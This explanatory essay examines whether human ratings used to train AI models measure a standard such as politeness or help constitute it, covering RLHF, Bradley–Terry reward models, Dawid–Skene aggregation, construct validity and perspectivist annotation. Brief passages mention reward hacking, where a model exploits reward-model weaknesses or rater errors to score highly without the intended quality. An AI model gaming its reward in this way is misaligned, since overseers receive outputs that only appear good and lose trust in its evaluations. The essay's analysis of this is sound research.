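# When human ratings set the standard an AI model is trained to meet

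## Two roles a human rating can play in training an AI model

Companies train AI language models partly on human ratings. They pay raters (many papers call them "annotators" or "labelers") to judge which of a model's answers is better, or whether an answer is polite, offensive or careless with private information. Training then adjusts the model to write more of what the raters favoured. The target of the training is the quality that the developer wants the model to have or to avoid, such as politeness.

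For some targets, a rating is clearly a report that can be true or false. If a rater marks a wrong sum as correct, the sum is still wrong. Politeness is less clear, because whether a message is rude seems to depend partly on how people take it. A rating of politeness might report on a standard, or it might help set the standard.

Two claims by writers on AI safety reflect these different roles. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and his *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) lists reasons to expect it to kill everyone. In point 20 he writes, "Human raters make systematic errors", meaning regular, predictable errors that do not cancel out as ratings accumulate. A model that learns to predict the ratings perfectly also learns the errors, and if it then seeks the highest ratings, it will favour the cases that raters wrongly score high. *On the lethality of biased human reward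 ratings*, a forum dialogue about point 20, gives an everyday example. Queues fill 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the visitor's memory of it, so a rating given afterwards misdescribes the day. The argument assumes that there is something a rating can get wrong, such as how the day went or what people want.

Sophie Bridgers, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the other claim in December 2024, when she wrote that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values". She was commenting under *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post on combining human and AI judgment that she had written with Jain and colleagues. The post had called humans "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. A reader named Charlie objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. Bridgers granted that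 "accuracy" was a misleading word and offered the new wording instead. She wrote that people can still misjudge their own values, for example under time pressure. But in her view, something is a human value only if humans hold it, and an AI's action is in line with human values only if humans, judging in the best conditions, find it desirable.

Yudkowsky and Bridgers both allow that a tired rater can get an answer wrong, but they disagree about the standard that makes it wrong. For Yudkowsky, the standard is what people really prefer, and ratings describe it badly. For Bridgers, the standard includes a further human judgment, made under better conditions. Her milder phrase "source of information" hides this difference, because a witness is also a source of information but doesn't cause the event. Charlie accepted that phrase but still disagreed with most of the rest.

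### From ratings to a trained model

The usual way to train an AI model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps: rating, aggregation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the best-documented early case, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022.

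The first step is to collect ratings. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, and OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the winner only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so it may not be a good answer.

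When several people rate the same item, the developer has to combine their answers, which is called aggregation. A majority vote produces a single label, while a label distribution keeps the share of raters who chose each answer. The choice of method matters because raters often disagree. OpenAI's contractors, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the standard formula, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

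P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If raters pick A over B seven times in ten, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85. Only the differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding five points to every answer changes none of them. The reward can therefore rank answers, but it cannot by itself show that an answer is polite enough.

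In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to raise its average score. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Human raters are usually no longer involved at this stage, and the reward model's scores take the place of their ratings. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons.

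Liu and colleagues describe the reward as an unobserved measure of an answer's quality, which noisy human choices partly reveal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters differ. Fitting a reward model doesn't require any of these assumptions. The same formula would fit the same choices if there were no hidden quality and the reward only summarized what one group of people tends to pick. A good fit is therefore no evidence about which role the ratings play.

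Developers rely on human ratings most when they have few other ways to judge an answer. If software can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they can train the model on the result. Politeness and tone have no such check, and Liu and colleagues list politeness among the qualities that are hard to capture in a single "correct" response. People find it easier to say which of two answers is more polite than to write the ideal one.

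### AI judges in place of raters

AI models now make many of these comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles and an AI judge picks the answer that better fits one of them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias, so an AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake. Companies still buy human ratings and regard them as a competitive advantage.

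Human ratings still matter when an AI judge replaces the human rater. Judges that learned from human evaluations inherit their biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes. Developers also commonly test a judge by its agreement with people. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) reports such a test, in which an AI judge sorted remarks by politeness strategy, such as blunt criticism or criticism by hint. The judge matched the human label on 91% of 43 items on which two researchers had agreed, but on only 70% of 135 items from an older dataset, where it recognised one of 14 hints.

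The researchers explain that the people who labeled the older dataset knew what the speaker privately thought, while the judge saw only the remark. When the speaker had privately given the performance zero out of three, the labelers could see that "It was interesting" was veiled criticism. In both tests the human label was the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct, and what it recorded depended on what the labelers knew.

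### Measuring a standard and making one

Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* contains the classic form of the problem. Euthyphro proposes that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Both answers pick out the same acts, but under the first the gods detect piety perfectly, while under the second their love makes an act pious.

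The same question applies to raters. People may judge a message rude because it is rude, or it may be rude because people judge it so. In the first case, a rating measures the rudeness. In the second, the judgments that raters express constitute the rudeness, meaning that they make the message rude. Raters could agree perfectly in either case, so agreement can't show which one holds. A better test is to imagine that everyone's judgment of the message changes while the message stays the same, and ask whether its rudeness changes too.

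Ten raters may all call a drug dose safe for a child, and it may still damage the child's liver, because the drug's effect does not depend on their opinions. Raters can only measure whether the dose is safe, and their ratings deserve no more weight than any other equally accurate measurement. Fact-checking is similar. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the DeepMind post, reports that combining human and AI ratings of whether AI outputs were factually correct, using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine them, worked better than using either alone. A result like this makes sense because the facts do not depend on who checks them.

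If everyone in an office came to treat bare commands as normal and nobody felt slighted by them, it would be hard to say what made a bare command there rude. Offensiveness is similar. A word can become an insult while its spelling and dictionary meaning stay the same, because people have begun to use it and hear it differently. Privacy also depends partly on what people expect and accept, which helps explain why a doctor may pass a test result to a specialist but not pass the same result to the patient's employer. Philosophers call a property response-dependent when a thing has it because suitable people would respond to it in a certain way.

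All three targets also have parts that raters can only measure. For example, whether a file reached a stranger and whether a remark hurt the person who heard it are questions of fact, and a rater can be wrong about either.

### Whose judgment might count

If judgments help set a standard, it matters whose judgments they are. They could belong to at least four parties, and people running a training project can easily fail to distinguish them.

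The rater is the most visible of the people involved and often the least connected with the case. Ouyang and colleagues state that their method aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. They also note that the contractors had not written most of the prompts and might misread what the user wanted.

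Raters may not resemble the wider community, meaning the group whose manners or expectations are at stake. OpenAI looked for contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which suggests that it wanted them to look beyond their own taste. It also hired a separate set of raters who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older model, GPT-3, about as often as the original contractors did. This is useful evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of the 40 original contractors. It is weaker evidence about the preferences of any wider community, because the new raters came from the same suppliers.

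A model's answers also affect people other than its user, such as someone who receives a message it wrote or whose medical history it reveals. Few of these people are among the raters. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether an assistant should serve only its user's preferences or also those of others, and holds that there must at least be limits on what users can have it do to other people.

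Finally, the developer shapes the result before anyone rates anything. Coyne lists the developer's decisions as whom to hire, what to ask them, how to combine their answers, and how to check those answers. Answers can be checked against gold labels that the designers set themselves, or with a statistic such as kappa, which corrects raters' agreement for chance. OpenAI at first asked its contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. It asked about narrower matters instead, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. It also told contractors to put helpfulness first when they rated for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same answer could therefore get a different rating even if no contractor had changed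 their mind about it.

### The claim worth testing

Hardly anyone could accept the strongest claim, that a rating by itself makes a message rude. It would mean that a slip of the mouse could make a message rude, and that a developer could turn abuse into courtesy by hiring different raters. Some ratings also don't express a judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and such answers are poorly suited to setting a standard.

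The view that human judgment plays no role in making the standard is almost as hard to defend, because it implies that a whole community could be permanently wrong about its own table manners.

The remaining claim is that human judgments *partly* constitute targets such as politeness. On this view, the judgments of suitable people help make an act acceptable, as do other things, such as the relationship between the parties or the harm the act does. We can therefore still criticize what people happen to accept. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to fit people's circumstances). People who have grown used to insults, for example, may no longer object to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues against treating preferences as basic at all, either in what they are or in what they justify.

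The partial claim also has practical consequences. If ratings only measure a quality, then raters can be wrong about it, disagreement among them is a sign that some of them are, and a model games the ratings when it scores well without having that quality. If raters' judgments also help to set the standard, all three conclusions need to be reconsidered.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a model to write polite messages at work and asks ten raters about the message "Send me the report by noon". Seven call it rude. The other three, who are the only raters who work in the recipient's field, do not. Nobody has asked the recipient. A majority vote would record the message as rude, and a label distribution would record 70% for "rude", but neither would show that the three who disagreed work in the recipient's field.

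The literature contains four competing views of what the ten ratings are. On the measurement view, a rating is a fallible measurement of a fact that does not depend on the raters. The perspectivist view treats each response as valid for the rater who gave it, and so keeps the spread of responses. On the community view, a community's shared attitudes and practice make the norm, and raters provide evidence of both. On the authority view, a rating settles the question because of who gives it and by what procedure. Coyne sets this view beside two other models, one in which raters extend the developer's own judgment and one in which they supply evidence.

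## Ratings as measurements of an independent fact

On the measurement view, the message "Send me the report by noon" was either rude or not rude before any of the ten raters read it. Each rater is like a thermometer that may be inaccurate. Either the seven who called the message rude or the three who did not are wrong, and the developer has to work out which from their ratings.

This view explains much of what developers do. They train raters for the same reason a laboratory calibrates its instruments. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes the usual routine in language research: write guidelines, have two or more people label a sample independently, measure how often they agree, and revise the guidelines if agreement is too low. Developers also test raters on items with known answers, which only makes sense if a rater can get an answer wrong.

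Outvoting a rater makes sense if that rater has probably misread something. More raters help because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation of twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. A majority vote found the true label 81.2% of the time with three raters per item and 91.0% of the time with seven. On the same ratings, the Dawid–Skene statistical model from 1979 found it 88.2% and 97.0% of the time.

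### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses errors in patient records. Several doctors might take a history from the same patient and record different answers, with no true answer available to check them against.

In the model, each item has one true label, which nobody sees, and each label has a prevalence, or how common it is. Each rater has an error table, which lists how likely that rater is to give each answer for each true label. For example, one rater might call 90% of rude messages rude, but also 30% of the polite ones.

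A developer who knew the error tables could calculate the most likely label. For each possible label, they would multiply its prevalence by the probability of each answer the raters gave, assuming that label was true. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two labels, here called A and B, where A is true of 20% of items and B of 80%.

| Rater | Says A when the truth is A | Says A when the truth is B | Answer given |
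|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | A |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | A |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | B |

The product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for A and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for B. Two of the three raters chose A, but its probability is therefore only 11%, because A is rare and rater 3 seldom misses it.

In practice the developer knows neither the labels nor the error tables, but could estimate either from the other. Dawid and Skene therefore alternate between them, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the two steps. The developer starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as each item's share of votes. Treating that guess as true, the developer counts how often each rater gave each answer to estimate the error tables, then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of every label. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid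 and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", although Traganitis, Pagès-Zamora and Giannakis (2017), in *Blind Multiclass Ensemble Classification*, point out that it may not reach the best-fitting solution.

The model also handles unreliable raters better than a simple vote does. Random answers have no effect on the result. If a rater calls nearly everything rude, another "rude" from them counts for little, but a rare "not rude" counts for a lot. Even a rater who is always wrong is useful, because the developer can reverse their answers. Passonneau and Carpenter distrust agreement as a sign of quality because two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly.

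### Splitting a label into its parts

An error table records how often a rater goes wrong but not why. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychology to separate the causes:

observed label = truth + item difficulty + rater bias + situational noise

For yes-or-no labels, the sum stands for a hidden tendency, which a curve converts into the probability of a correct label.

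Item difficulty comes from the item itself. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", it is unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk, so even careful raters may misread it. Rater bias stays with a person from one item to the next, as when someone without medical knowledge repeatedly marks a true claim about vitamin D as false. Situational noise is temporary, so a tired rater may get a question about Venus wrong after getting it right earlier.

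Separating these causes matters in practice because each needs a different remedy. Clearer instructions may help with a confusing item, but they won't help a tired rater.

Chew and colleagues tried the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and two months later the same raters reviewed all the labels and the reasons given for them. Taking the consensus label as the truth, the researchers found that the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on unambiguous ones. But they had used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

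They then changed the standard and counted a label as wrong only if the rater who gave it later rejected it. Differences in error rates between items almost vanished, and large differences between raters appeared. Raters were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which would be surprising if ambiguity simply caused mistakes.

Chew and colleagues concluded that a separate truth for each rater described these data better than one shared truth. Their framework allows for this by adding a personal term to the truth. One rater may consistently find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another consistently does not, and neither has made an error. The researchers present this as evidence rather than proof, since there were only four raters, and raters can also agree because they share a rule of thumb. Still, they found evidence against a single truth using a method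 designed to measure errors around one, and on a task much closer to logic than to manners.

### Ten raters and odds of 256 to 1

The ten-rater example shows how much the measurement view can extract from a divided vote. Suppose that each rater is right 80% of the time, whether or not the message is rude, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose also that the message was as likely to be rude as not before anyone voted. If it is rude, seven raters were right and three were wrong. If it is not, seven were wrong and three were right. The ratio of the two probabilities is

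(0.8^7 × 0.2^3) / (0.2^7 × 0.8^3) = (0.8 / 0.2)^(7 − 3) = 4^4 = 256

The odds that the message is rude are therefore 256 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. Each vote for "rude" multiplies the odds by four and each vote against divides them by four, so only the size of the lead matters. A vote of 52 to 48 would give the same odds.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If raters are right only 60% of the time, the odds fall to about 5 to 1. If only one such message in a hundred is rude, they fall to about 2.6 to 1, even with raters who are right 80% of the time. On the measurement view, a minority can also outweigh the majority. The three dissenters work in the recipient's field and may know its manners better. If they are right 95% of the time and the other seven 60%, the odds are about 400 to 1 that the message is *not* rude.

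The most important assumption is independence, which means that, for a given true label, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. Independence lets the developer multiply the probabilities. Traganitis and colleagues list it as a standard assumption.

Suppose instead that the seven raters learned office manners from the same handbook and are repeating its rule about bare commands. Their seven votes then count as one. If the other three raters are still independent, the odds that the message is rude become 4 / 4^3, or 16 to 1 against.

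A milder shared bias also makes the vote much weaker evidence. Suppose that one inoffensive message in ten has some feature, such as a missing "please", that makes each rater 80% likely to call it rude. The same 7 to 3 vote then gives odds of a little under 10 to 1. Adding raters can never push the odds above 10 to 1, because these inoffensive messages would also get large majorities for "rude".

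AI judges are especially prone to this problem because they often share training data and designs. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proved that a method that wrongly assumes judges are independent can keep making errors at a steady rate however many judges it combines, even if each judge is better than chance. Human raters who work from the same guidelines may share biases too. Careless answers don't always cancel out either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters leaned towards judging content less harmful.

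A statistical model of the ratings can account for bias that judges share. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that allows for two explanations of agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates both as new judgments arrive. But if every new judge has the same bias, further agreement does little to show which explanation is right, so the developer needs some judges without that bias.

### Whether a rating captures the quality it is named after

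Even a perfect estimate of the hidden label could measure the wrong thing. Raters asked about politeness might respond to formality instead, and mark down any message with a contraction. If all ten did so, the Dawid–Skene model would produce high-confidence labels that track formality, and the developer would treat them as labels for politeness.

Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the question of whether a measure captures the quality it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to study it when no single outside standard is good enough. They imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too.

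The two explanations lead to different predictions about other results. If the test measures anxiety, patients with anxiety disorders should score high, and scores should be only weakly related to career aims. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole system of expected relations a nomological network. There is more reason to trust a measure as more of these predictions come true, and less if they keep failing.

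A developer could check politeness ratings in the same way. Messages that raters called rude should make recipients feel slighted more often than other messages do. Adding an insult should worsen a message's rating, and removing a contraction should barely change it. Checks like these can reveal that the ratings track formality instead of politeness, and high agreement among raters can't replace them.

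### The missing outside check

The main objection to the measurement view is that nothing outside human judgment could check the hidden label for politeness. If raters call a drug dose safe, a doctor can examine the patient's liver, but if they call a message rude, the developer can only collect more human judgments, from an expert, the recipient or a larger crowd. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) likewise checked judgments about privacy against the researchers' own gold labels. Chew and colleagues used the raters' consensus as the "truth" at one point and the raters' later opinion of their own labels at another.

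The Dawid–Skene model can't be used to answer the objection, because it assumes that each item has a single true label. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied it to two datasets in which dozens of people had rated each item as safe or unsafe. The model gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It did so by estimating that raters recognised safe items only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli thinks this mistakes legitimate disagreement for incompetence, but grants that the comparison doesn't prove it. The comparison used the raw split of votes as the standard, so someone who believes each item has a single true label could reply that the model had found it.

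The votes can't even show which hidden label means "rude". They are equally likely whether the message is rude and raters are right 80% of the time, or the message is polite and raters are right 20% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes the general form of this ambiguity. Researchers usually resolve it by assuming that most raters do better than chance. That assumption could be false for drug doses, but it is hard to say what it would mean for nearly everyone in a community to be worse than chance at recognising its manners.

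Defenders of the measurement view can reply that psychologists measure attitudes without an outside check. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale of attitudes toward the church, which its makers tested by comparing the scores of churchgoers and non-churchgoers. Going to church is not the same as approving of it, so attendance could not settle anyone's true attitude. But if the two groups had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the scale.

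People can even come to trust a measure more than the judgments it started from. People first noticed temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings matched what they felt. The readings then turned out to fit melting points and gas pressure better than touch did, and physicists eventually explained why. Today, if a room feels cold but the thermometer reads 25°C, most people will suspect they are ill.

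The reply does show that a hidden quality can be real and measurable without one decisive check. But it doesn't show that politeness is a hidden quality of messages, because politeness and attitudes differ in an important way. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct is an attribute of people. In machine learning, as Chew and colleagues point out, the true value belongs to the item being labeled. An attitude toward the church can exist in someone's mind before they see the questionnaire, and it helps cause their answers. A message has no such inner state. The best candidate for its hidden politeness is a fact about how certain people would take it. That fact still depends on human responses, even though ten raters can be wrong about it.

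The thermometer comparison fails in a similar way. If a politeness meter had matched human judgment for years and then marked a message as rude, although the sender, the recipient and everyone else who knew the situation were content with it, most people would conclude that the meter needed fixing. Melting points and gas pressure can provide evidence that a thermometer is right, but the evidence that the politeness meter was right would consist largely of more human reactions.

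Psychology's own record is also a reason for caution. *Validity in Psychological Tests* cites a 2017 review by Flake and colleagues, which found that researchers often gave consistent results as their only evidence of a measure's construct validity. But ratings labelled "politeness" could be consistent even if they measured formality. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) warns that even a finding that other researchers can repeat may be false if its measures are not valid.

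Cronbach and Meehl add that people can validate a measure together only if they broadly agree on what the quality involves. If one person counts only open assault as aggression and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them that a measure is valid. Politeness may not meet this condition either. Two offices that disagree about whether a bare command is rude are in much the same position.

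The measurement view is easier to defend if the developer replaces "Is this message rude?" with a question about particular people, such as "Would most people in the recipient's field feel slighted by this message?" The ten ratings would then be predictions, and a survey of people in that field could show that the seven were wrong.

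## Every rater's response as valid in its own right

On the perspectivist view, the ten raters can all be right about "Send me the report by noon". A developer who holds this view keeps all ten answers instead of using them to estimate one hidden label.

Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early case for this approach in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked online workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, used in patients with severe kidney failure, to a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". The medical vocabulary defines these as different relations, but the sentence doesn't make clear which one it expresses, and most experts couldn't tell either.

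Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement among workers is information about the sentence. Their workers all agreed about a sentence that named antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that described how people short of antibiotics used the insecticide DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Giving each sentence a single label would make the two look equally clear. Aroyo and Welty therefore recorded how many workers chose each relation, and found that the proportions stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence.

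Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. Plank traces variation to several causes, including ambiguous items, uncertain raters, real differences of opinion and questions with more than one correct answer. These causes support the perspectivist view to different degrees. Two readings of an ambiguous sentence can both be right, no matter who reads it. An uncertain rater may have no perspective to preserve. Only real differences of opinion suggest that the right answer might vary between raters.

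### The weak form and the strong form

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two forms of perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect labels from many raters and combine them into one label per item. In the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to copy each item once per rater, so the training data would contain the noon message ten times, seven times marked "rude" and three times "not rude".

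The weak form is compatible with the measurement view. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans judge political images, Sirotkina (2026) describes the weak form as assuming that a correct answer exists and lists the Dawid–Skene model among its typical methods. Sirotkina describes the strong form as making correctness relative to a group.

However, a developer can keep every label without believing that every label is correct. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and each expert disagreed with the majority on at least 11% of them. A patient either has the condition or doesn't, so when radiologists split, some of them are wrong. The split is still worth keeping because it shows a doctor that the case is hard. Cabitza and colleagues even list a model's potential to learn typical patterns of human error as a benefit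 of their approach.

The strong form of this view combines a method with a claim about the target. The evidence is much better for the method than for the claim, and the claim is far more plausible for politeness than for radiology.

### A consensus that most raters had not chosen

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) had 82 raters label about 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if no two of the first three agreed on a label. Before training a model, the researchers removed any label that only one rater had given a comment, to reduce noise.

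In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski showed how this rule applied to the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Of the five raters who read it, one chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the last approval and desire. Approval was the only label with two votes, so it became the consensus, although three of the five raters had not chosen it. Three or more raters agreed on only 31% of the comments in the dataset.

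The model that Demszky and colleagues trained reached an average F1 score of 0.46. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. Kucharski scored the raters against the same consensus labels and found that the model beat 87% of the raters. Kucharski thinks the model had, at best, learned the researchers' rule for combining people's answers, and doesn't take the result to mean that it understood emotion better than people do.

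This is good evidence against the rule, but weaker evidence that each rater was right. One comment can express excitement, relief and gratitude together, so the five raters may have disagreed less than their labels suggest. The instructions also asked which emotions the *writer* had expressed. If the writer had told the third rater that no admiration was intended, the rater would have had reason to think they had misread the comment.

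### Asking for a belief or for the use of a rule

Whether a developer should record raters' own views depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to collect labels. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own beliefs, as they would in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief that the developer has written into guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets are neither, because their creators never decided how to handle raters' own opinions.

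To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20. Each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but received different instructions.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
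| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Agreement of 73.9% sounds high, but in the descriptive group one of the two labels was much more common than the other. Two people who labeled at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67.4% of the time, so kappa is

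(0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.20

Raters in the control group saw the prescriptive question and a definition, but not the detailed guidelines. They agreed with each other no more than the raters who were asked for their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their raters. The prescriptive group's high agreement must therefore have come mainly from the guidelines. Without them, raters seem to fall back on their own views.

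A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is right about hate. Aroyo and Welty had already warned that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. The guidelines for one 2002 project told raters to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos of the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital.

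Low agreement is also hard to interpret because, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, differences of belief look much like mistakes when no correct answer is specified. Critics object, too, that hate is not a matter of individual feeling.

The ten ratings of the noon message mean different things depending on which of the two questions the developer asked. If the question was "Do you personally find this message rude?", a seven-to-three split shows how the ten raters' reactions differ. If the question was whether the message broke a company's style guide, the split means that some raters misapplied the guide or that the guide is unclear. The developer has to choose the question before collecting the ratings, because the ratings won't show which one the raters were answering.

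### Scoring a model against many answers

A developer who keeps every answer needs a new kind of ground truth. It can be a label distribution, which for the noon message is 0.7 "rude" and 0.3 "not rude". It can also be a separate answer for each rater, which shows that all seven raters outside the recipient's field called the message rude and none of the three inside it did.

For a label distribution, the usual training formula still works. Cross-entropy penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that people chose:

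H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) × ln q(y)

Here p(y) is the share of raters who chose label y, q(y) is the probability the model gave it, and Σ means the sum over all labels. With a single gold label, p is 1 for that label and 0 for the others, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the model does best by predicting 0.7 and 0.3. Sirotkina notes that using the shares takes a one-line change to the code.

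Cross-entropy is less suitable for comparing finished models. The Manhattan distance is simpler, since it adds up the gaps between the predicted and the actual shares:

D(p, q) = Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The table gives both scores for four possible predictions about the noon message. Lower is better.

| Predicted share of "rude" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
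| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.58 |

A perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.61 here, but it would score 0 if all the raters had agreed. A model's average score therefore depends partly on how divided the raters were. Cross-entropy also gives a worse score to a prediction of 0.9 than to one of 0.5, although both miss the true share by the same amount. The Manhattan distance is 0 for any perfect prediction and is the same for both of those misses.

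When the ground truth is a separate answer for each rater, the natural score is the error rate, the share of raters whose answer the model got wrong. A model can predict the distribution of answers perfectly and still have a high error rate. Suppose it predicts "rude" for all three raters in the recipient's field and for only four of the seven outside it. Its predicted share of "rude" answers matches the true share of 0.7, so its Manhattan distance is 0, but it gets six of the ten raters' answers wrong.

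### How well models predict raters

The main public test of such models is Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of contests in which teams train models on the same data, labelled by raters who disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third contest, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. It covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase, and whether one sentence follows from another, after the 2023 contest had covered offensive language, hate speech and misogyny. The organisers stopped using cross-entropy to score predictions because it behaved counterintuitively, and used the Manhattan distance for the irony data.

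The irony dataset contained nearly 19,000 online exchanges in nine languages, each labeled by about five raters. The winning system, Opt-ICL, had an average Manhattan distance of 0.422. With two labels, that means its estimate of the share of raters who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that predicted the most common distribution for every exchange was off by about 26 points.

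Individual raters were even harder to predict. Opt-ICL predicted 28.9% of their answers incorrectly, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

Models did much better when they had a lot of data from each rater. In the dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, the same four people labeled the 500 items and explained their answers. The best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. But the leading systems used the raters' explanations as input, so they may have relied more on those stated reasons than on what they had learned about each rater's outlook.

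The three highest-ranked systems predicted each rater's answer, then added up these predictions to get the distribution. In tests of Opt-ICL, examples of a rater's earlier answers helped a great deal, while demographic details hardly helped. These results give developers a practical reason to keep individual answers even if they only want the overall distribution.

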